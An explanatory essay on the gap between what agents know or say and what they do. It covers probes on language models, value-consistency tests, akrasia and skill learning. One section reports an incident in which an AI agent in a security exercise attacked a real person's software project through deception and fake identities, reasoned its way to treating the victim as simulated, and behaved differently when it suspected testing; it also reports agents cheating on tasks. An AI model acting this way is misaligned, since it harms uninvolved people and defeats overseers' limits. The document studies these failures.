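Models don't usually write down everything they take to be true before they act, so their judgements are often harder to establish. Okcu, Wang and colleagues tried to estimate these judgements in a simple game in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026). OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, had to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. At each step it saw the whole grid and whether it had the key, reasoned in writing, and moved left, right, up or down. If it moved into a wall, it stayed where it was.

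The researchers estimated what the model believed by training probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. One probe estimated which of the 39 open cells the model was in, and others estimated whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together they gave a probability for every possible state of the game. The researchers then estimated what the model valued using inverse reinforcement learning, which meant looking for values that would make its actual moves as likely as possible. For example, if the model usually steps towards the key, the cells near the key get high values.

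They then calculated what they call the belief-action gap:

R = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

Here s is a possible state of the game, a is the move the model made, and a′ stands for each move it could have made. T(s, a) is the state that move a leads to from state s, and g is the value inferred for that state. E is an average over all possible states, weighted by the probabilities from the probes. So R measures how much better the best available move looked than the one the model made, given its estimated beliefs and values. If the model made the move that looked best, R is zero.

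Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the model is in cell A and a 20% chance that it is in cell B, and the model can only move up or right. The table shows the value of the cell each move would lead to.

| Move | From A (80%) | From B (20%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Right | 1 | 3 | 1.4 |

If the model moves right, R is 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2. If it moves up, R is zero, even if it is really in B and up is the wrong way, because R is meant to exclude mistakes that come from a wrong belief about position. Okcu and colleagues measure the value lost to uncertainty separately. In this example, a model with no uncertainty about its cell could move up from A and right from B, which is worth 2.2 on average (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3), or 0.6 more than always moving up.

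The researchers compared the moves gpt-oss-20b made after reasoning with those it made when forced to answer immediately. Over 3,194 decisions, the average R was 0.467 without reasoning and 0.268 with it. But the model's estimated beliefs became less precise. The probe's guess was the exact cell 34.8% of the time before the reasoning and only 13.1% after it, and the share of its guesses within one step fell from 95.5% to 60.8%. The cost of uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Reasoning therefore seems to have brought the moves closer to the model's beliefs and values without improving its estimate of where it was.

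That doesn't mean the model no longer represented its position. The probes read its activity at the end of the prompt in one case and at the end of the reasoning in the other. Just before a move, that activity may reflect the move more than the cell. Probe errors can't explain the fall in R, since R also fell, from 0.514 to 0.288, in the decisions where every probe was right.

The inferred values are a weaker part of the measurement. Without reasoning, they predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves from states not used in the fitting, compared with 25% for choosing at random among four moves. With reasoning, they predicted 45.2%. R compares each move with the one these values favour, so some of the fall in R may only mean that the values better fit the moves made with reasoning.

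Okcu and colleagues also found three more direct examples, in which the model walked into a wall but, when asked separately whether the cell in that direction was blocked, correctly said yes. Three examples from a set chosen for its failures can't show how common this is. The question also drew attention to the wall, which the model perhaps hadn't considered when it chose its move. The models that Ahn and colleagues tested often noticed a flaw only when asked about it.

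To see how the choice developed, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. It typically settled on its final move about halfway through, after changing its preference six times on average. In 161 cases, it switched from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of those it answered all six questions about its current situation correctly. This supports the idea that a model's choice can go wrong while its beliefs stay right. But a model can be right about where the walls are and whether it has the key and still misjudge the shortest route, so some of those 66 may be failures of planning.

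### When a probe can read what a model doesn't report

Probes can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (March 2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, 400 messages and case descriptions about patients. Physicians had judged that 144 described a hazard, such as a dangerous combination of drugs, and that 256 didn't. The model had to say whether there was a hazard and what to do about it. By the researchers' count, its answers flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%), but a probe trained on its internal activity separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues subtract the first percentage from the second and call the result a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

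This subtraction doesn't make sense because the figures measure different things. AUROC, the same score as the AUC used to measure data leakage, is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. The 45.1% is the share of hazards that the model flagged, which depends on how readily it flags cases. A model that flagged everything would reach 100%, and one that rarely flagged anything might reach 10%, even if both ranked the cases equally well.

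Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified about 96% of the 400 cases correctly, and the model answered 281 of the 400 (70%) correctly. Part of this 26-point gap comes from how the researchers scored the answers. Their program searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" but missed others such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better program, the share of hazards flagged rose to 72.9%, so the model had flagged the hazard in about half of the 79 cases first counted as missed.

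The probe may also have had an easier task than recognising hazards. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages. A classifier that labelled every physician-written case a hazard and every real message harmless would be right 80% of the time, so the probe could have relied partly on differences in style. Its AUROC was already 96% at the earliest layer the researchers examined, before most of the model's processing, so the wording of the messages may have provided much of the signal.

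Even a probe without these problems would show only that a classifier can find the information in the model's activity. The patient's message contains the information too, so containing it is not enough to count as knowing it. The probe also learned what counts as a hazard from physicians' labels that Qwen never saw. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information in the model's activity and see whether the answer changes.

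Basu and colleagues tried several ways of changing a model's internal activity to correct its missed hazards. They found 3,695 internal features associated with hazards and raised the 20 strongest to the levels typical of detected hazards. This corrected none of the 79 misses and caused no new misses among the 65 hazards the model had detected. Pushing the model's activity in the direction that distinguished detected hazards from missed ones worked better. At the highest strength, it corrected 19 misses and caused 4 new ones. They conclude that the model has the knowledge but that current methods can't reliably turn it into correct answers. It is also possible that the answers never depended on most of the information the probe could extract, or that the changes were too crude to show whether they did.

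Okcu and colleagues had similar trouble changing moves by altering a model's internal activity. When they pushed gpt-oss-20b's activity in a direction associated with a particular move, it made that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than when they pushed in a random direction. Changing its written reasoning was far more effective. When they added a sentence to the reasoning saying that the model's second choice was the right move, the model switched to that move every time if it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases if the probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed its preference less than 10% of the time.

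*Inside-Out* (2025) describes hidden knowledge that is harder to explain away. On some factual questions, a model could rank the right answer above every wrong candidate but didn't produce it in 1,000 attempts. A superficial difference between cases, such as who wrote them, could produce a good average over many cases, but it is less likely to explain why the right answer to a single question ranks above every wrong one. However, the model failed to produce the answer, so these results don't show what it would do with the fact once it had it.

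### Whether training can connect knowledge and behaviour

In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) accepts that we may credit chatbots with knowledge because they answer so many questions correctly, but denies that they base their behaviour in conversation on that knowledge. Broersen argues that the core technique for training language models can't fix this disconnect, however much data developers use, and thinks it also explains why chatbots make things up. Developers have extra techniques for making chatbots behave ethically, but Broersen argues that these leave the disconnect in place and can make it worse. Zhang's theory that models explain and calculate along separate paths leads to a similarly pessimistic view.

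Several results seem to count against this. Reinforcement learning made small models explore more and lose less reward. Reasoning brought gpt-oss-20b's moves closer to its estimated beliefs and values. After Ahn and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B on its own responses, it pointed out far more of the flaws it had previously found only when asked.

Broersen could reply that behaviour can improve without coming to depend on knowledge. A model rewarded for pressing new buttons may just learn a habit of pressing them, regardless of how it answers questions about the upper-confidence-bound rule. The button experiments can't rule this out, because collecting more reward doesn't show why the model made its choices. A narrower gap also doesn't refute the claim that the gap will never disappear.

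The added sentences are a better test because they change the written reasoning, and the choice changes with it. Such a strong effect is good evidence that a model's stated judgements can influence what it does. But the sentences worked even though they only asserted that a move was right and gave no reason. The model's choice depended on what was written in its reasoning, whether or not it was true, and acting on knowledge should require more than that. This dependence helps when the reasoning is right, but it also makes the model likely to act on a confident mistake.

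Judgements about other people raise the same problem. In the SimpleToM test, a Llama model recognised what people knew but was much worse at predicting what they would do. *Bridging the Gap between Theory of Mind and Action in LLMs* introduces ToMA (Theory of Mind-to-Action), a benchmark of cooperative and competitive situations that tests whether models act on such inferences themselves. A buying agent would fail to do so if it correctly inferred that the seller was desperate to sell today but still offered the full price. Models that reasoned well about other people's minds didn't always act strategically, and in some failures their actions didn't match their reasoning.

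A model that chooses badly after a correct inference may have ignored the inference, or it may have lacked a good strategy. For example, a buyer can know that a seller is desperate and still not know how low to bid. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to tell the model what the seller was thinking and check whether it could then name the right action.

The remedy proposed with ToMA is to make a model analyse other people's mental states explicitly before it decides, so that the decision depends on the analysis. Written reasoning influenced gpt-oss-20b's moves, which suggests that this could help. But writing the analysis first does not guarantee that the decision will follow from it. Gemma 2 27B wrote out its scores before choosing a button, yet it pressed the wrong one after about three in four of its correct calculations.

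## Stating a rule and following it

A smoker can believe smoking is a mistake, say so, and still light another cigarette. Unlike a model that calculates which button is right but presses another, the smoker breaks a standard they accept for their own conduct. Greek philosophers called this akrasia, usually translated as weakness of will or lack of self-control.

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denied that people ever knowingly choose the worse option. On his view, a smoker who really knew that quitting was better would quit, so one who keeps smoking must think, at that moment, that a cigarette is the better choice. Aristotle replied in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that this plainly conflicts with what we observe, but he kept part of the idea. He argued that a person can have knowledge without using it, as someone asleep or drunk does. Drunk people can recite proofs and verses without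 following what they are saying, and Aristotle thought that people overcome by appetite talk about right and wrong in much the same way. In his example, someone has a general belief that forbids tasting something, but also believes sweet things are pleasant and sees that this thing is sweet. Appetite then leads them to taste it.

Aristotle also distinguished between people whose behaviour looks the same from outside. Impetuous people act before thinking about what to do. Weak people think it through, reach the right conclusion and then abandon it. Self-indulgent people chase pleasure because they believe they should, so they aren't akratic.

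### Biases that people know they have

Psychologists have found a related problem with cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgement. The title of Santos and Gendler's *Knowing is Half the Battle* (2014) comes from the slogan of *G.I. Joe*, a 1980s cartoon whose episodes were followed by a short moral lesson. They call the slogan the G.I. Joe fallacy, because they think knowledge is a "shockingly tiny portion of the battle" in most real decisions. People who know that $19.99 is practically the same as $20.00 still feel that they are getting a much better deal, and knowing about this effect doesn't remove it. Santos and Gendler argue that behaviour depends more on habits, on how people manage their emotions and on which situations they put themselves in. On that view, the smoker would do better to stop buying cigarettes than to read more about lung cancer.

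Their piece is a short essay without data, and some of its examples are weak. They say that a prisoner will still seem a better candidate for parole after lunch to someone who knows about ego depletion, the supposed weakening of self-control with use. Two years later, 23 laboratories tried to reproduce ego depletion and found almost no effect. Most of the other examples are about how things feel. A shopper can feel that $19.99 is a bargain but still round it up to $20 and leave the shop without buying anything.

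Feelings like this resemble an optical illusion in which two equal lines look unequal even after someone has measured them. People who know about the illusion still see unequal lines, but they know to trust the ruler. Other biases are more like bad habits, and training can reduce them. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested such training on 290 graduate students. Each student had a single session of training against confirmation bias and also solved a business case about whether a racing team should enter a race despite a history of engine failures. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and nobody told the students that it was related to the training. Because of scheduling, some students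 did the case after the training and others before it. Those who had already been trained were 29% less likely to choose the worse answer, the one that fitted their first impression.

The case was still coursework, and who trained first depended on the timetable, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment in a workplace. The trained students also still chose the worse answer about 71% as often as the others. But nothing in the case reminded them of the training, and without a reminder most students in Gick and Holyoak's experiments failed to use the general's story. The result fits Santos and Gendler's main claim fairly well, since a training session gives people practice as well as information.

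Information without practice may even do harm. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007), Yudkowsky cites research in which people examined political arguments they disliked more critically than ones they liked. Those who knew more about politics did this more, because they had more material for counterarguments. Yudkowsky thinks knowledge of biases works the same way. Someone who learns that experts tend to be overconfident can use this to dismiss any expert they disagree with, and never apply it to their own opinions. Yudkowsky therefore tries not to mention overconfidence before explaining how clever people argue their way out of unwelcome conclusions. The essay relies partly on people Yudkowsky has met, so it shows that the harm can happen, but not how often.

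### What models endorse and what they choose

*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the values that language models state with the choices they make. Its Words and Deeds Consistency Test has 1,225 pairs of questions. The first question in each pair asks for an opinion, a value or a piece of theory, and the second describes a situation and asks what to do.

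In one pair, the first question is whether children should learn to compete or to co-operate. In the second question, a summer camp counsellor is choosing between an obstacle course that tests children's individual skills and a team-building challenge. A model that favours co-operation in the first question but picks the obstacle course in the second counts as inconsistent.

Random answers would be consistent on half the pairs. GPT-4-Turbo, the most consistent of the 12 models, averaged 76% across the test's four subject areas. It did best on ethical values (84%) and worst on other personal values (67%), such as wanting to make one's parents proud. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, scored 49%, no better than chance.

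The mismatches don't have to mean that a model holds one value and acts on another. A model with no opinion might pick one answer the first time and the other the second. GPT-4-Turbo's answers were mismatched on 24% of the pairs, which is about what we would see if it had a settled view on half of them and guessed on the rest. The situations also bring in other considerations, since someone can prefer co-operation in general and still think an obstacle course would be fun for one afternoon.

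Xu and colleagues conclude that the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant makes the inconsistency worse. Their main scores don't clearly support this. Of the five models they tested before and after such training, three became more consistent and two less. Their conclusion rests on a second measure, which compares the probabilities a model gives to each option. A model that, before this training, gives the options nearly equal probabilities on both questions scores very well on this measure, because the two sets of probabilities are similar. Once training makes it favor particular options more strongly, its probabilities can differ more between the two questions.

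In a more informative experiment, they trained several small models to reverse their answers to one kind of question, then checked whether the answers to the matching questions changed too. Those answers changed only a little, and not always in the same direction as the training. Getting models to think about the relevant belief before they chose an action didn't fix the problem either. Xu and colleagues infer that models store what guides their words separately from what guides their choices. This resembles Zhang's theory of separate paths, but the models were small and are now old.

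People are inconsistent too. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, January 2026) tested them alongside the models. The researchers turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, called ValAct-15k. Each question offers four actions, each expressing a different value, such as security, achievement or kindness to others. Ten models answered these questions and a standard questionnaire on which values mattered to them. Fifty-five people each answered the same questionnaire and a sample of the questions, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 47 who had paid enough attention.

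The values people reported had a correlation of 0.41 with the values behind their choices, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. For the models, the correlation was 0.32. Each correlation covers only ten values, so the difference is too small to show that people are more consistent. The researchers also calculated both correlations from average results, which are weak evidence about any one person.

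Some of the weak match must come from the measurements. When people saw the same situation twice, they chose the same action only 69% of the time, so their choices couldn't have matched any questionnaire perfectly. The advice questions may also measure something other than values. All ten models made almost identical choices, and the average person's choices correlated with theirs at 0.99. Perhaps most people and models chose the same actions because those actions were better advice, whatever the chooser's values.

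Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to treat the gap as unique to machines. If researchers had tested only the models, 0.32 would have looked like evidence that machines don't mean what they say. The potemkin tests had no human baseline, so people might show a similar gap on those too. But similar results don't show that people and models fail for the same reason.

Huang and colleagues also told four of the models which value to follow. When asked to pick the action that best expressed it, the models were right 88.7% of the time on average. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who strongly held that value, and the largest drop was 6.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement. Huang and colleagues suggest that models resist playing a role, but the models may also have been playing it realistically, since even a very ambitious person doesn't choose the most ambitious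 option every time.

### An attack that the model called harmful

In all these tests, an "action" is an answer to a multiple-choice question. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has evidence from an agent that could affect the outside world. In July 2026, it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The agent went outside the exercise and attacked a real, uninvolved person's software project, using deception to try to get harmful code accepted. The attempt failed, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

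Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against misuse were off. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported that Anthropic nevertheless called the deception "a severe form of dishonesty".

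To find out why it happened, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the moment just before the attack. On long tasks, an agent periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from that moment, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's owner was a real person and that the internet was real. They then either let the model carry on, with a simulator providing the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the attack.

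With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But the additions made no difference when it carried on with the task, and it continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 additions. Only a separate section telling it not to attack had much effect, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the project's owner was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and actions in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

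These runs all started with the attack already under way. In a broader test, agents started from 100 simulated security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed, and had to decide for themselves whether to attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model reached the final stage of an attack, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Reached the final stage | Main reason for not doing so |
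|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 usually stopped because it found no way to succeed. It might attack more often if attacking were easier, and it often attacked in the recreated incident. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs, its output described the results it was getting as fabricated.

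Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also far more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models follow the rule better or recognise the test better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

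### How much cheating varies

Agents also break rules in more ordinary work. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

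InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's models varied widely, from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Whatever causes cheating, developers can evidently make it rare on tests like these.

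These figures measure only behaviour, so they don't show whether the models thought they were doing anything wrong. In separate experiments, UK AISI asked models about their own attempts to cheat, and the models described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they admitted the action but said it was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Like Aristotle's self-indulgent person, a model that sincerely thinks an action is allowed isn't acting against its own standard.

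### Three explanations for the broken rule

The agent may never think of the rule while it is working. This is the missing-cue problem that kept students from using a story they remembered, and it would make the agent like Aristotle's impetuous person. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models explicitly considered the harm in only 11–57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. Reminders also help. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of security tasks and found that strict instructions not to cheat reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But forgetting can't explain the runs in which a model considered the harm and attacked anyway. It also doesn't easily explain why 16 additions to Mythos 5's summary had no effect, since the information was in the text the model was working from.

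Alternatively, the agent may think of the rule but care more about finishing the task, like Aristotle's weak person. The best evidence for this is how Mythos 5 argued. It often claimed, for bad reasons, that the project's owner was simulated. For example, it inferred that the owner was an AI because the project had a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all favoured the conclusion that the attack was acceptable. Mythos 5 used them more than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish their tasks.

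The one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. The owner really was a person, so a model that concluded this had good evidence and less need for bad arguments. The researchers also had no access to details of the training. Still, as Mythos 5 got further into the task, it became more likely to say that the owner was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this. That is easier to explain if the task was influencing its judgement. Kouremetis's results also suggest this, since some models given strict instructions stopped searching the internet for answers and started looking for them in the test's own systems.

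The last possibility is that the model has no settled judgement and calls the attack harmful only because the question suggests that answer. Asking whether an attack would harm a real person makes "yes" the obvious answer, and in some models the mismatch largely disappeared when the researchers asked a plainer question. Several models also gave the same answer however much information the summary contained. But Mythos 5's answers changed as the evidence accumulated, so the question alone can't have produced them.

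For Mythos 5, then, competition from the task seems the most likely explanation, with forgetting as a contributing cause in the runs that never mention harm. For the other models, the evidence leaves all three explanations open. Existing reminders can't show which is right because they are also orders. An agent told not to attack may have remembered a rule it had forgotten, or it may have received a new instruction strong enough to compete with the task.

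A better test would start from the same moment in many tasks and make three separate changes. In the first, researchers would require the agent to write down, before each important step, whom the step affects and whether it is allowed, without suggesting an answer. In the second, they would keep this check but tell the agent that finishing the task matters little. In the third, they would ask a separate copy of the model about the step in several ways, such as "is this allowed?" and "is this forbidden?", and ask about harmless steps too. The explanations predict different results from these changes.

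| If the rule is | Neutral check before acting | Check, with a less important task | Differently worded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Most violations stop | Few violations are left to prevent | Judgement stays the same |
| Outweighed by the task | Violations continue, often with excuses | Violations fall | Judgement stays the same |
| Stated only because the question invites it | Little consistent effect | Little consistent effect | Judgement changes, and harmless steps also look wrong |

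The neutral check might also make the agent suspect that someone is testing its conduct. If it behaved well for that reason, it would look as if it had only needed a reminder. Researchers could make this suspicion less likely by including the same check in thousands of routine tasks.

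## What practice adds to written knowledge

Someone who has only read a rule has to remember it in the middle of a task. With practice, people often no longer need to. An analyst who has built many models may split the data at the start of each one without thinking of the rule. The psychologist John Anderson developed a theory called ACT (Adaptive Control of Thought), which describes how a skill develops from the first reading of an instruction to the point where using the skill takes almost no thought.

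### From an instruction to a skill

In ACT, declarative knowledge consists of facts, and procedural knowledge consists of productions, which are rules that link a goal and a situation to a step. For example, someone who programs in LISP may have the production "if the goal is to get the first item of a list, then write CAR", where CAR is the LISP command that returns that item.

Anderson (1985), in *Skill Acquisition*, describes a learner called BR, who had practised LISP's existing commands for about five hours and had just read how to define new ones. Her first exercise was to define FIRST, which does the same as CAR. She had a general template and a worked example that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius:

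`(DEFUN F-TO-C (TEMP) (QUOTIENT (DIFFERENCE TEMP 32) 1.8))`

DEFUN marks the start of a definition. After it come the new command's name, its input in brackets, and the calculation.

BR had no production for writing definitions, so she used the example as a model. She copied DEFUN, put FIRST in place of the name, and saw from "(TEMP)" that she needed a name for the input, for which she chose LIST1. She already knew CAR. But in the example, the first thing after QUOTIENT is in brackets, so she put brackets around the input to CAR as well:

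`(DEFUN FIRST (LIST1) (CAR (LIST1)))`

The example needs the brackets in (DIFFERENCE TEMP 32) because that expression is itself a calculation. BR also put brackets around LIST1, which isn't a calculation, so LISP treated it as an unknown command and returned an error. BR tried a remedy that had worked for this error before, got a wrong answer, and only later removed the brackets. More than half of the 38 learners who did this exercise with a computer tutor made the same mistake.

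At this stage, BR was interpreting facts with very general productions, such as one for copying the solution to a similar problem. ACT avoids Ryle's regress because these productions apply the facts, and she had them before she read about definitions. Interpretation is slow, though, and a learner who loses track of a fact has to go back for it.

Anderson (1981), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, argues that turning instructions into productions immediately would be dangerous, though it might seem more efficient, because productions control behaviour directly, whereas people can doubt a fact. Suppose someone tells a gullible child that whatever you want has already happened. A child who stores this as a fact will soon notice that it is false and ignore it, but one who acquired it as a production would never try to achieve anything.

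The next stage is compilation. After Anderson's computer simulation of BR had solved the exercise, it combined many of the steps into two new productions. Roughly, they were:

- If the goal is to define a command with one input, write DEFUN, the name and the input in brackets, then work on the calculation.
- If the goal is to fill in a value and that value is the command's input, write the input's name.

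Neither production refers to the temperature example, so the simulation no longer had to consult it. Compilation joins consecutive steps and builds in facts that the learner previously had to recall. Someone who phones Mary for the first time recalls her number and dials it digit by digit. After enough calls, a single production may replace all these steps: if the goal is to phone Mary, dial 432-2815. Anderson mentions knowing some numbers this way, as something to dial rather than as a fact.

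The learners' second exercise was to define SECOND, which returns the second item of a list. The calculation is harder than in the first exercise, but the form of the definition is the same. The median number of errors in that form fell from 2 to 0, and the median time to type the definition fell from 237 seconds to 96. Compilation predicts this improvement but may not be its only cause. By then the learners had also written a correct definition of their own, which was a better model to copy than the temperature example.

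Another of Anderson's experiments is better evidence. Learners worked out the results of pairs of LISP commands, such as removing the first item of a list and then taking the first item of what remains. Some pairs came up three times as often as others, but each command came up equally often overall. The lists changed every time, so learners couldn't remember the answers. Over four days, they took 6.55 seconds on average for the frequent pairs and 8.61 for the rare ones. They had evidently learned something about the pairs that they didn't get from practising the single commands.

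That experiment also shows the last stage, strengthening. Each successful use strengthens a production, which makes it apply faster. Frequent pairs have two advantages, since learners compile them sooner and then use them more.

Skills made of productions should carry over to a new task only if the task uses the same productions. Anderson and a colleague tested this with text editors. People who had spent two days on one line-by-line editor were almost as fast on a second as people in their third day of using it. The two editors have different commands but divide the work into the same steps. Practice with them helped much less with EMACS, a full-screen editor. People who had only retyped marked-up pages gained nearly as much on EMACS, probably because they too had learned to read the marks.

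In ACT, practice also helps with the missing-cue problem. Something has to bring a fact about test data to mind, but a production includes the situation that triggers it. An analyst's production might be "if the goal is to choose columns and the table is still whole, split it first", so choosing columns is the cue. But this production covers only that situation. The analyst might still scale the columns before splitting, because scaling would need its own production.

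### The power law of practice

People get faster with practice, but by less and less. The usual formula for this is the power law of practice:

T = aN^(−b)

In the formula T = aN^(−b), T is the time taken on attempt N, a is the time taken on the first attempt, and b measures how quickly the time falls. Anderson gives 0.1 to 0.6 as the usual range for b. Suppose a task takes 100 seconds at first and b is 0.3. The tenth attempt takes 100 × 10^(−0.3), or about 50 seconds, the hundredth about 25, and the thousandth about 13. Each halving in this example therefore takes about ten times as much practice as the last. A fuller version of the formula adds a constant for the fastest time anyone could reach.

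ACT explains the curve mainly by the strengthening of productions with use. Part of the time a production takes is inversely proportional to its strength. If every use added the same strength and none of it faded, that part would halve whenever practice doubled, and b would be 1. But people forget, so strength builds more slowly and b is less than 1.

Researchers disagree about whether the curve is a power law. The main alternative is an exponential law, in which each attempt removes the same fraction of the time that practice can still save. Under a power law, that fraction shrinks as practice goes on. According to *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018), Newell and Rosenbloom found in 1981 that the power law fitted all 15 of their datasets better, but they had averaged the times of different people. When three researchers fitted each person's times separately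 in 2000, the exponential law was better for most people.

Averaging people's times can produce a power law that no individual follows. Suppose two people both start at 100 seconds and improve at constant rates, one halving their time every 5 attempts and the other every 50. Their average time falls by about 28% over the first 5 attempts, but by only about 7% between the 50th and the 55th, because by then the faster learner has almost no time left to cut.

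Evans and colleagues allowed for a slow start and reanalysed the experiments from 2000 along with a later one. An exponential law with a delay fit best in a clear majority of the tasks. The delay makes sense where people discover a better method partway through. For example, someone checking whether F + 9 = O at first has to count nine letters on from F, but after enough repetitions may remember the answer. A single smooth curve can't describe that change well. All these laws describe speed, so they don't show whether someone applies a rule in the right cases.

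### Knowing more than one can tell

BR began with written instructions. Many skills have no instructions, or none that help much. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called the missing part tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For instance, people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. He thought all knowledge, including what is in textbooks, rests on tacit knowledge.

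The term "tacit knowledge" now covers several things. Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has written it down. The people who have it may be keeping it secret, may not realise that anyone needs to be told, or may not know that it matters.

Other knowledge could be written down, or already has been, but wouldn't help a novice. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, describes physicists in Glasgow trying to repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. The crystal hangs from a thread, and keeping the thread very short helps. A published diagram showed a short thread, but readers could easily take the diagram for a rough sketch, and the Glasgow group used a longer thread. The clamp also had to grip the thread sharply, but not so sharply that it cut through, and a beginner who reads this still doesn't know how sharp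 is right. The group matched the Russian result only in 1999, during a Russian colleague's second working visit.

There may also be knowledge that nobody can put into words. Collins's example is the ability to form acceptable sentences in one's native language. Children learn to do this from the people around them, and adults do it without knowing how.

### Building a laser from published papers

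The best-known study of tacit knowledge in science is *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins. He followed laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at normal air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the first one in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at each. He later visited five in North America.

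Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Every laboratory that learned to build one had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had already done it, or hired someone who had worked there. One visit often wasn't enough, and they would call or visit again after a failed attempt. Another group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but couldn't get it to work and gave up.

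Scientists published the early papers mainly to establish who had done it first. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always contains enough to prove success "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some scientists also answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more.

Secrecy was only part of the problem, because the builders themselves didn't know which details mattered. One laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant. For another design, the original builders passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that the shape had to be very precise. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make to that standard. Another filed them roughly to shape, and an American laboratory used pieces of aluminium banister rail. Both sets worked well. Collins estimated that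 sharing this information would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

Collins found most of the laboratories by asking each one for the names of others, a method that could miss an isolated group working only from papers. He also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and checked grant applications and citations, but found no such group. Still, he did not rule out that someone could build the laser from publications alone. A much more detailed article had since appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers, and an American laboratory was trying to follow it, though its scientists began by telephoning the authors to check the measurements.

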